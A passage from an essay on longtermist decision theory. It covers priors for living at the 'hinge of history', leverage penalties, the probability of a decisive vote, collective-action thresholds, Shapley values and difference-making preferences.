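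It would be strange to settle a question in physics this way. Faced with such evidence, Yudkowsky would re-examine the prior. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence that favours it by ten billion to one shouldn't just settle on 10⁻⁹⁰, because they have probably misjudged either the prior or the evidence. But he sees no better alternative to combining some kind of leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, and he calls the problem wide open.

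### 166 bits of evidence

The penalty is much less severe for the numbers that longtermists use. One bit of evidence is evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, so each bit doubles the odds that the claim is true. For the 10⁵⁰ expected lives in Bostrom's estimate, the leverage penalty gives a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰. Since 2¹⁶⁶ is about 10⁵⁰, 166 bits of evidence would bring the odds to roughly even.

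Ordinary observation can provide that much evidence. Anyone who flips a coin 166 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that had a prior probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰. Yudkowsky does a similar calculation for a future with 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, and he puts the prior chance of being one of the early few on whom all the rest depend at around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thinks we get those bits by looking around the room, because only people on the early Earth see rooms like ours.

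He then considers someone who thinks they are special even for an Earthling. Perhaps 10,000 people in history will make a major contribution to a project that saves the future. That is one in ten million of the humans who have lived so far, so it takes another 23 bits. This seems minor compared with the improbability of being an Earthling at all.

But these 23 bits are the ones that matter to a donor, and they are much harder to get. Looking around a room doesn't provide them, because everyone alive can do that. Yudkowsky says that remembering a visit to the donation page of an existential risk charity is enough to pick someone out as one of the 10,000. That memory shows that the person is a donor, but he defined the group as people who contribute to a project that works, and remembering a payment is no evidence that the project works. The arguments for the project are evidence, but unlike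 coin flips, they don't each add a bit regardless of what the others show. If the first step of an argument is wrong, the later steps may be worth nothing.

Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake. Some people accept a prior of one in a million without question, then dismiss all the evidence against it because many deluded people also think they are important. Nothing could convince them that they were in a position to help, even if they were. He is right that they should examine the prior as critically as the evidence.

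### MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

Parfit asserted that we live at the hinge of history but said little to defend it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to make the claim precise and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true. People who believe it usually think either that we are in a time of perils or that "value lock-in" is near. In a lock-in, someone would use a new technology, most likely AI that surpasses humans, to make their own values govern the rest of history.

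MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do then if someone spends it directly instead of investing it. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should act now or save. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Spending it now makes sense only if we have much better opportunities than our successors will, or if something stops us from passing it on.

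The definition also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed humanity's whole future, but had no way of knowing it, would have lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time, but not an influential one. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics but chose not to, would count as highly influential despite changing nothing. Influentialness is therefore close to controllable influence, since both depend on what a person can foresee.

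MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests reading "among the most influential" as being in the top million. For the prior, he uses the self-sampling assumption from Bostrom's work. Roughly, this means that before looking at the evidence, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from all the people who ever exist. If m people out of n have some property, the prior probability of having it is m/n. For example, the prior chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

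If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million.

He then asks how strong the evidence would have to be. A Bayes factor, the L in the leverage penalty, is how likely the evidence is if a claim is true divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Raising a prior of one in 100 million to a probability of one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. Statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive", and a randomised trial that only just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3. The arguments for a time of perils or for value lock-in are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened yet, so MacAskill finds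 it hard to see why they should count for more than such a trial, let alone three million times more.

### Why the claim is fishy

Improbable things happen all the time. Every shuffled pack of cards comes out in an order that had a chance of about one in 10⁶⁸, and we don't doubt the result. But if the cards come out sorted by suit and rank, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result fishy, meaning that it is improbable on our assumptions and much more likely on some other explanation that isn't too far-fetched. If it seems to me that I am one of the most influential people ever, the other explanation is that I have reasoned badly.

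There are reasons to expect people to reason badly about how important their own time is. What happens around us is more vivid than what happened long ago or will happen later. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, MacAskill included, have a motive to overstate the danger. He quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer his rivals and told him, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin later unified China, so Li Si was right that the moment was important, but plenty of other advisers must have told their rulers something similar.

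In an earlier version of the argument, the forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill supposed that one century in a hundred would give its inhabitants convincing signs that they lived at the hinge of history, even though they didn't. He mentioned the rise of the major religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars as candidates. Such signs would then have a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior of one in 100,000 only to one in 1,000. He put the probability that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, and said that this range felt made up.

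### We know that we are early

The priors so far leave out some obvious facts about us, two of which MacAskill himself presents. The first is that humanity still lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everyone, and any given sum of money is a larger share of the whole economy than it would be in a civilisation of many solar systems. The second is that economic growth is too fast to last. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth brings new technologies quickly, including any that might decide the future.

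He accepts that these facts should change our estimate a great deal, and says that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. This already removes most of the improbability. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the top million all live in the next 3,000 years, and that ten billion people live in each century. That makes 300 billion people, so the chance that a random one of them is in the top million is

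0.5 × 10⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in 600,000. It is still small, but over a trillion times larger than one in a million trillion. The reason is the same as in Yudkowsky's calculation, namely that the hardest part to believe is that we live so early, and we have excellent evidence that we do, unless civilisation is about to end and we aren't early at all. MacAskill's remaining objection is that these facts apply just as well to people in the next few centuries as they do to us.

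Ord thinks the prior itself is wrong. In a comment on the 2019 post, he argued that it should favour early times, because extinction or lock-in can happen only once and rules out any later decisive event. He uses the mathematician Laplace's rule that if something hasn't happened in n periods, and we have no idea how often it happens, the chance of it happening in the next period is about 1/n. Humans have existed for some 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of one in 2,000 for this century. But Ord prefers to measure history in human lives, and he estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. That gives 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule he prefers.

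MacAskill replied that by the same rule, the first human should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord would not apply the rule to strength, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. When someone asked how likely it was, under the rule, that the decisive event had already happened, Ord answered that, measured in centuries, there was only a 1 in 2,001 chance that it hadn't. He admitted that this "reflects poorly on the prior". But he thinks MacAskill's prior has a similar fault, because it implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, whatever the state of the world. The two priors differ by a factor of thousands or more, and neither is trustworthy enough to settle the matter.

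### Mogensen's first reply: the average of 1/N

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the claim MacAskill tests assumes a vast future. For Parfit, the hinge of history was a time when humanity's survival is uncertain. On MacAskill's version, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge would also know that humanity will survive for a very long time, so they would have no reason to worry about extinction.

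Mogensen suggests assuming only that the expected number of future people is vast. Let N be the number of people now and in the future, in millions. If we knew N, the self-sampling assumption would give a prior of 1/N for being among the million most influential. Since we don't know N, we should calculate 1/N for each possible future and take the probability-weighted average, E(1/N). This can be very different from 1/E(N), which we would get by averaging the population first and then dividing 1 by the result.

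Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last and a 90% chance that 10²⁴ people will live.

| Outcome | Probability | People now and in the future | Chance of being in the top million |
|---|---|---|---|
| This generation is the last | 10% | 7.7 billion | 1 in 7,700 |
| Humanity has a vast future | 90% | 10²⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The correct prior is

E(1/N) = 0.1 × (1/7,700) + 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵,

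or about one in 77,000. The average population is 0.9 × 10²⁴, so the tempting method gives about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸. The correct figure is more than ten trillion times larger, which is why Mogensen says that a 10% chance of being the last generation raises the prior by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

Nearly all of the one in 77,000 comes from the first row. Someone who tries to prevent extinction is worried about that row, though MacAskill could reply that the chance is as small as ever in the second row, where the vast future happens. If this generation is the last and some of its members could have prevented that, they were extremely influential by MacAskill's own definition, just like the person who could have talked to Hitler. The trillions of people who were never born don't make this less likely, because the self-sampling assumption counts only people who exist.

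So I think Mogensen is right that the prior isn't astronomically small, but it is still low. Raising it from one in 77,000 to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is 86 times the threshold for what statisticians call decisive evidence.

### The argument from 1600

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on priors. He asks whether an educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the far future should have acted directly or passed their money on to us. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice. They had no modern science and couldn't have known how long humanity might last. They also thought slavery was natural and approved of violence against heretics, so their best efforts might well have done harm. MacAskill thinks we are better placed than people were in 1600, 1920 or 1970. If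 influence has risen with knowledge, and knowledge keeps growing, our successors should be more influential than we are.

The recent part of this history is doubtful. MacAskill wrote in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that even a few decades ago an altruist concerned with the far future would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas MacAskill credits, replied in the discussion of the post that Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing had already discussed advanced AI and global disaster. Many scientists of the early and mid-twentieth century also feared engineered plagues. Shulman thinks 1960 may have been a much better time than today for one more altruist to start work on these dangers, because almost nobody else was doing it. MacAskill accepted that his claim was at least too strong, and probably wrong.

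Mogensen finds it surprising to say that influence grows at all, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round. MacAskill can say it only because he leaves investment out of influence, and people in 1600 could do much of what they could for the future by influencing those who came after them. But it is unclear what he counts as investment. He includes time spent recruiting more altruists, yet he treats shaping a society's values through religious institutions as a possible opportunity for direct spending. He doesn't say how to classify money spent on recruitment, or efforts to give existing altruists more power. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of distant benefits, everything longtermists do for the far future would be investment, and they would have no choice to make between investing and spending directly.

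Even with a clear line, a rising trend in direct spending wouldn't show that we should save. Suppose that spending a unit of money directly did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 10 today, and that investing it did the same amount of good at each date. Direct spending has become ten times better, but it is still exactly as good as investing. MacAskill would have to compare the two at each date, and he looks only at direct spending.

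This matters for people who work on catastrophes, because much of their work is research and training other people. Depending on where the line falls, MacAskill's argument is a reason to do either less of this work or more. Other definitions of the hinge of history have problems too. In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) assessed six definitions from the literature and one of their own. They asked whether each definition gives human agency a central place, bears on decisions and has implications for the use of resources, and found none that fully does all three.

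### MacAskill changes his mind

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that he co-founded, MacAskill moved away from his earlier scepticism. He contrasted the "outside view", which starts from historical base rates and expects broad trends to continue, with the "inside view", which starts from a detailed model of how something works and sometimes implies that those trends will break. His article had taken the outside view. In early 2020, for example, people who used the inside view and took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see that the world was about to change dramatically.

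After writing the article, MacAskill informally tracked which approach predicted better. He concluded that the inside view did, at least when certain people in and around his community used it. His examples were the pandemic, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He added that some of these people had bet money on their views and beaten the market by a wide margin.

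He also thought the evidence about AI had become far better. Researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and AI models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability that would let AI speed up its own development. Finally, he thought the next five to ten years were unusual because investment in AI was making a shift that can happen only once, from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one.

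MacAskill's scorecard is weak evidence by itself. He wished he had kept it more formally, and he was judging people whose views he knew well, so his earlier warning about confirmation bias applies. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, didn't share many of his new views. But the scorecard does bear on fishiness, because if people who reason this way have often been right about surprising things, they are less likely to be reasoning badly when they say that the present is unusual.

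The evidence about AI is stronger, but it mostly shows that our time may be pivotal. To be influential in MacAskill's sense, people also need to know what to do. In the same interview he noted that AI companies were trying to build systems as capable as humans, and said that, as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society with trillions of AI beings in it would look like.

### An influential time and an influential person

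Even if the next ten years are the most influential in history, most people alive then may have no unusual influence. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the rural Central African Republic. There may be excellent opportunities to protect the future, but if the farmer can't reach them, the influence of the time makes no difference to the farmer's choices. MacAskill therefore prefers to assess "person-times", meaning particular people at particular times.

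In the two-outcome example, the prior probability that our generation is the most influential from now on is at least 10%, because no later generation can be more influential if ours is the last. But the prior probability that a given member of this generation is among the million most influential people is only one in 77,000. Even a convincing argument that we live at a decisive time is therefore only a small part of the case for one's own importance.

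A person deciding whether to work on AI safety isn't a random member of the human race. They may have money, training or access to people in power. In the discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill said he was more inclined to believe that he and his colleagues could have an extraordinary impact if the main reason was that they cared about something others neglected, rather than that they had greater insight. Neglect is a more modest explanation than insight, and it is easier to check because one can count the people working on a problem and the money they spend.

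It also means that each person's influence tends to fall as others join. Shulman made this point about AI safety and population ethics, where the founders did far more per person than people who later make the field 1% larger. Someone who took up AI safety twenty years ago may therefore have had a better claim to unusual influence than an equally able person who starts now, even though the decisive time, if there is one, is now closer.

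## Theory: one person's share of a joint result

Newcomers to a cause usually add less than its founders did, and in a very large group each member may seem to add nothing. In elections, the standard example, voters together decide who governs, but hardly any single voter will ever change a result. A movement to prevent catastrophes might likewise achieve a great deal even though any one donor could have kept their money with no visible effect. Whether that donor made a difference depends partly on the facts and partly on how we work out one person's share of a joint result.

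### Parfit's five mistakes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes five mistakes that people make when they calculate one person's contribution to a joint result. They divide a benefit equally among everyone who helped. They consider the effects of each act but not the combined effects of several acts. They ignore very small chances, very small effects, and effects that nobody can perceive.

To show what is wrong with equal shares, Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can raise the miners' lift by standing on a platform, and four are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she joins, her equal share of the hundred lives is twenty, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved all the miners without her, so her joining saves no one and the ten people die.

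Equal shares can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could save fifty people somewhere else. His share of the miners is twenty-five, so saving the fifty looks better, but if he leaves, all hundred miners die. Parfit in effect uses counterfactual impact instead. Then the fifth rescuer in the earlier case saves nobody at the platform, while each of the four indispensable rescuers saves a hundred. Parfit accepts that four people can each save the same hundred lives, because each does it with the help of the others.

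So it matters whether people are replaceable, meaning that someone else would do the task if they didn't. If we can save either one man's life or another man's arm, and we know that somebody else will save the life, Parfit thinks we should save the arm. In practice, replacement is rarely so complete. The next applicant may do the job less well, as in the earlier example, where the first applicant added 0.2 percentage points to a project's chance of success. The rejected applicant may also do good elsewhere. If they add 0.1 points to a similar project, taking the job is worth 0.3 points.

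Counterfactual impact can still mislead when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter changed the result, given what the other did. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, or right because it belongs to one that does good. But he doesn't think people should join a group that is already large enough. If a water cart for wounded men in the desert is full, someone who arrives with another pint has no reason to pour it in.

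A pint added before the cart is full can matter even if nobody notices it. Suppose a thousand people each add a pint, and a thousand thirsty men share the water equally. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, which is too little to feel, but together the pints give each man a full one. Anyone who ignores imperceptible effects has to say that nobody had a reason to contribute.

Parfit illustrates his argument about small chances with nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million or less. If a hundred reactors each had a thousand parts, and each part had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days. A single attempt to prevent human extinction lacks this repetition. Parfit would still count its small chance of success because the stakes are so high, but opponents of fanaticism reject this step.

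### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Parfit also discusses voting. He put the chance that one vote in a large marginal state would swing a US presidential election at about one in a hundred million. There were then about 200 million Americans, so voting was worthwhile if the better president would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting.

The chance of a deciding vote depends on the number of voters and on how likely the forecast makes an even split. Suppose N other people vote, and let f be the probability density of a candidate's vote share at 50%. The possible shares are 1/N apart, so the chance of an exact tie is about

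f × 1/N = f/N.

Suppose a million people vote, and the forecast is a bell curve centred on 51% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Then f is about 17.6, and one more vote has about a 1 in 57,000 chance of being decisive. The chance falls to about 1 in 1.1 million if the forecast is centred on 55%, and to about 1 in 13 billion if it is centred on 60%.

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, compares this chance with the benefit to everyone. Let b be the average benefit per person if the better candidate wins. A deciding vote is worth only half the total benefit, because it either makes or breaks a tie, and a tie could go to either candidate. If everyone votes, the expected benefit of one more vote is

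½ × (b × N) × (f/N) = ½ × f × b.

The number of voters cancels out, so a large electorate is no reason to stay at home. A safe seat may be, because a vote is worth much less when the result is easier to predict. If b is $100, a vote is worth about $880 to the public when the forecast is centred on 51%, $44 at 55%, and less than half a cent at 60%.

One can put a lower limit on the chance of casting the deciding vote without a detailed forecast. Andrew Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a proof by Ord that assumes only that the forecast has a single peak. Let u be the probability that the underdog wins and N the number of voters. The underdog wins with any vote share above 50%, which is half of the possible range, and no share in that half is more likely than an even split. The density at 50% must therefore be at least 2u,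 and the chance of a deciding vote at least 2u/N. Barnett raises the minimum to 10u/N by also assuming that at least half of all upsets are within ten percentage points. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, 11 of the 12 upsets were that close. Under this assumption, if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each voter has at least a 1/N chance of deciding the election.

Some philosophers have calculated far smaller values. Jason Brennan imagined an election with 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting a candidate whose victory is worth $33 billion. A vote for her would be worth about 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. Barnett explains that Brennan treated the votes as independent tosses of a slightly biased coin. With so many tosses, the result would almost certainly fall within a tenth of a percentage point of 50.5%, and no pollster knows public opinion that precisely. If the coin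 is exactly fair, the same vote is worth over a million dollars.

In US presidential elections, a vote matters only if the voter's state is tied and the state's electoral votes decide the national result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated both probabilities from 10,000 simulations of the 2008 election based on late October polls. California's electoral votes had an 18% chance of being decisive, but if they were, the chance of a tie in the state was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire's had less than a 1% chance of being decisive, but the chance of a tie in that case was 1 in 70,000. A vote in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the national election. The average for the country was 1 in 60 million, and the chance in California, New York and Texas was closer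 to 1 in a billion. For 2016, Gelman (2016) gave higher figures for some close states, including 1 in 2 million for Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

If electing the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, then on the 2008 figures a vote is worth $3,000 in New Mexico, $500 on average and $30 in California. Gelman and colleagues estimated that an organiser who turned out 1,000 extra supporters in New Mexico would have had a much greater chance of swinging the presidency than a single voter, about 1 in 6,000.

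These estimates depend on the accuracy of the forecasts and, where a result is nearly certain, on how often forecasts go badly wrong. Gelman and colleagues put the chance of a deciding vote in Washington, DC at 2 × 10⁻¹². A normal bell curve, which makes large forecast errors less likely, would have given 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵. The expected benefit of a vote also depends on how sure the voter is about which candidate is better. Someone who is 60% sure, and would do as much harm if wrong as good if right, can expect a fifth of the benefit that a certain voter would (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). People who work on preventing catastrophes have no polls from which to estimate how close the result is, and they are often less sure than voters whether they are helping or doing harm.

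### Thresholds and slack

An election has one known threshold, but many joint results depend on unknown ones. Julia Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* describes how Shelly Kagan and other philosophers extend the argument about voting to such cases. A single car journey will probably make no difference to climate change, but it might push emissions past a point at which a drought or flood becomes worse, which would hurt a great many people. Multiplying the small chance by the large harm can give a substantial expected harm.

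In the simplest case, the expected effect of one act equals the average effect. Suppose every 1,000 signatures on a petition persuade one more legislator, and nobody knows how many people have signed since the last legislator was persuaded. Each signature then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that persuades another legislator. Its expected effect is 0.001 legislators persuaded, which equals the average effect, the number of legislators persuaded divided by the number of signatures.

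This only works if people have no idea how far they are from the next threshold. Suppose a parliament has to debate any petition with 100,000 signatures, and organisers expect 60,000, give or take 10,000. With the same kind of bell curve as before, one more signature has about a 1 in 75 million chance of securing the debate. The chance is just as small if they expect 140,000, because the petition then has slack (more support than it needs). If they expect 95,000, one more signature has a 1 in 28,000 chance, which is higher than the 1 in 100,000 we would get by dividing one debate equally among the signatures needed.

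Nefsky reports an objection by Mark Budolfson, who argues that there is almost never a chance of making a difference by driving. Even if one journey took emissions past a threshold, the emissions of billions of other people would have passed it a tiny fraction of a second later. John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even that delay could change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky doesn't accept this, because such a change is as likely to make things better as worse. She thinks a better reply is that emissions may one day peak and then decline. If the peak fell exactly on a threshold, every journey before it would have mattered. That leaves only an extremely small chance of making a difference, and the expected harm may be less than the pleasure of the drive.

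Nefsky adds that even a favourable calculation has an awkward result. Ms Lavish drives a large car for fun every Sunday, while Ms Green lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If the two trips produce the same emissions and enjoyment, and the calculation makes one trip wrong, it makes the other wrong too. Nefsky counts this against expected value as an account of our obligations. The objection doesn't show that the estimate of harm is wrong, so it matters less to someone who only wants to know how much difference they make.

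A member with almost no expected effect might hope to share in the group's importance, as Parfit's principle about sets of acts seems to allow. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count as part of the group that does. The philosopher Christopher Kutz answers that people take part in a joint action when they intend to do their share of it. Nefsky replies that taking part in this way may make them answerable for the result, but that it doesn't explain why they should act if their act couldn't help bring the result about. Donors therefore can't justify a useless gift by pointing to what the movement has achieved.

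### Donations, careers and signatures

Money is easy to divide, so a donation often fits the threshold argument quite well. If a charity hires another researcher for every extra $100,000, a gift of $1,000 has about a 1% chance of leading to a hire, so its expected effect is a hundredth of a researcher. But the charity may have large reserves, or a rich donor who covers any shortfall at the end of the year. In the second case, the gift mostly saves the rich donor $1,000, and its effect depends on what they do with that money.

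Even without such donors, the next gift may do much less than the average one. Suppose the cost of preventing a certain catastrophe is unknown, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1 million to $1 trillion, so that the cost is as likely to be between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. Spending $1 billion then gives a 50% chance of success, an average of 1 in 200,000 for each $10,000. But the next $10,000 adds only about 1 in 1.4 million to the chance of success. Greaves and MacAskill's method of scaling down a large programme in proportion would overstate the value of this gift by a factor of about seven. The gift is still worth something, because when the cost is this uncertain, any extra money might be enough to prevent the catastrophe.

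Budolfson's point about timing is more important in a research career. If a scientist discovers a way to prevent a certain kind of accident, someone else would probably have discovered it later. Suppose she is a year ahead of them, and the discovery removes a risk of 0.1% per year. Her counterfactual impact is then a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, even if people use her method for a century. A year, unlike the fraction of a second in the driving example, can be long enough for a catastrophe to happen. A career also gives someone many chances to notice what others neglect, which makes them harder to replace than one more donor. How much results vary between individuals is an empirical question.

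A signature is the weakest of the three. Nefsky notes that the problem she raises about driving also applies to petitions and protests, since it is hard to believe that one person's name or attendance would change a government's decision. Whether it could depends on how officials respond. If they pay a little more attention with each letter, one letter does a little good. If they react only to a mass campaign, one letter's chance of making a difference depends on how close the campaign is to the size it needs. Someone who recruits 1,000 signers can have a real chance of getting it there, like the organiser in New Mexico.

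### Counterfactual impact and Shapley values

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that counterfactual impact gives strange results when several people work together, and recommends using the Shapley value instead. To calculate a person's Shapley value, we imagine the participants joining one at a time, note how much the total rises when that person joins, and average this rise over every possible order of joining.

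Suppose a gain of 100 requires both Ann and Bob. Whoever joins first adds nothing, and whoever joins second adds 100. Each has a Shapley value of 50, the average over the two orders, but a counterfactual impact of 100, because the whole gain disappears if either one leaves. If either of them could have produced the gain alone, the first to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Their Shapley values are still 50, but each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have produced the gain anyway.

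| Who is needed for a gain of 100 | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Both Ann and Bob | 100 each | 50 each |
| Either Ann or Bob | 0 each | 50 each |
| A scientist and either of two funders | Scientist 100, funders 0 each | Scientist 67, funders 17 each |

In the last row, the scientist completes the project in four of the six possible orders, those in which she doesn't join first. Each funder completes it in only one. EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains that the shares always add up to the total and that people who contribute the same amount get the same credit.

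Shapley values can mislead people who are choosing what to do, so *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes too far in calling them the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. In Parfit's example with five rescuers, whoever reaches the platform fourth adds a hundred lives. Each of the five is equally likely to be fourth, so each has a Shapley value of twenty. If the fifth rescuer compares this with the ten people she could save alone, she makes the mistake Parfit warned about. Defenders of Shapley values can avoid it by treating the other four as already committed, but then she is the only participant left in the calculation, and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

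Counterfactual impact is therefore the better guide for choosing an act, although it can fail when people don't coordinate. Suppose two donors can save 12 lives by funding a project together, or 8 lives each by giving separately. If each expects the other to fund the joint project, joining it saves 12 lives and giving separately saves only 8, so both join and save 12 people instead of 16. Shapley values would have helped them notice the problem, because each donor's share of the joint project is 6 lives, fewer than the 8 each could save separately. Parfit's solution is that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade it to. If the donors talk to each other, they can compare the totals of 16 and 12 directly.

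Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, for instance when several organisations share a prize. Two people who could each have done the job alone both deserve some recognition, and counterfactual impact gives them none. But calculating Shapley values requires estimating what every possible subgroup would have achieved. With ten participants there are 1,024 subgroups, including the empty one, and most of them never existed. The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If Ann and Bob couldn't have succeeded without Carol, each of the three gets a third of the credit.

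### Adding up a movement's influence

Counterfactual impacts usually can't be added together. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate in which two of three judges vote for the winner. The winner and those two judges were each necessary for the victory, so each of the three can claim all of it. The same is true of a donation that saves a life, because other people whose help was needed can also say that the person would have died without them.

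A movement overstates its impact if it adds up the claims of members who were all needed for the same result, even when each claim is true. Suppose preventing an outbreak that would kill 900 people requires a donor, a scientist and a campaigner, all from the same movement. Each can truthfully report saving 900 lives, but adding their claims gives a total of 2,700. If ten people were needed, the total would be 9,000. Dividing the movement's total budget by such a figure also makes the cost of saving each life look far too low.

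Adding up counterfactual impacts can also make a movement look less influential than it is. If two of its teams would each have stopped the outbreak alone, both have a counterfactual impact of zero, but without the movement 900 people would have died. Shapley values avoid both errors, but they don't show whether the movement itself was replaceable. If a government agency would have stopped the outbreak anyway, the movement saved nobody, however fairly its members divide the credit. To find out whether the movement was replaceable, its members have to ask what governments, universities and other donors would have done if it had never existed.

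## Theory: wanting to be the one who helps, and acting without the group

Suppose a donor learns that a government agency would have stopped an outbreak without her movement's help. She might be relieved that the people at risk were safer than she had thought, but she might also be disappointed because she wanted to be the one who saved them.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that these reactions come from different desires. They call a person benevolent if that person prefers one outcome to another exactly when it is better. Someone with difference-making preferences prefers whatever lets them make a bigger difference themselves. The two desires usually lead to the same choice, so effective altruists have tended to treat them as one. The subtitle of MacAskill's own *Doing Good Better* includes the words "a Radical New Way to Make a Difference".

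A person who wants to be the direct cause of something good can make the outcome worse. For example, Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning in a pond with room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do the rescue better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. Thinking about her counterfactual impact would correct this mistake, because the rescue would have gone better without her.

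In a hypothetical case, Jon is on his way to help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, it has trapped twenty people and he will save six. If it is mild, it has trapped three and he will save two. If Jon always prefers to have a larger counterfactual impact, he will hope for the severe landslide, in which fourteen people die instead of one. His hope does no harm, because he can't control landslides. But people who have spent years trying to prevent a possible catastrophe, and would be sorry to learn that it was never going to happen, have a similar desire.

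### Playing safe with one's own contribution

These preferences can affect what people do when they are unsure they will succeed. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and thinks each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. He considers one slightly more cost-effective, so giving it everything has the highest expected value. But if he splits the money, the chance that he achieves nothing falls to perhaps 25%. Another donor, Evie, believes preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but her $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. She is tempted to give to a health charity instead, because it is much more likely to do some good.

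Both might explain their choice as risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a guaranteed $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. But Mustafa and Evie are averse to risk in the difference *they* make. The world contains many other donors and dangers, so aversion to risk in how the world turns out needn't favour the same choices. It might favour preventing catastrophes, much as it favours buying fire insurance that most buyers never claim on. Greaves and colleagues say that it can favour or oppose preventing them. One reason is that human survival leaves room for terrible futures as well as good ones.

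They give two arguments that aversion to risk in the difference one makes conflicts with benevolence. One argument involves only one person. Suppose a coin flip determines how many people in a village survive, and the person can do nothing, choose A or choose B.

| | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails | Saved by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
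| B | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

A and B each give a 50% chance of 10 survivors. Otherwise, 20 villagers survive with A and 21 with B. B is therefore at least as likely as A to reach any given number of survivors, and more likely to reach 21. This is called stochastic dominance, and anyone who cares only about the villagers should choose B.

Someone who dislikes risk in their own contribution may choose A, which guarantees that they save ten people. A simple way to represent this attitude is to value a contribution at the square root of the number of people it saves. A is worth √10, or about 3.2, and B is worth ½ × √21, or about 2.3. B would have to save 40 people on tails for this person to be indifferent. Greaves and colleagues mention a much lower threshold for the same square-root rule, but the arithmetic gives 40. The person would accept a worse prospect for the village to be sure of having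 helped.

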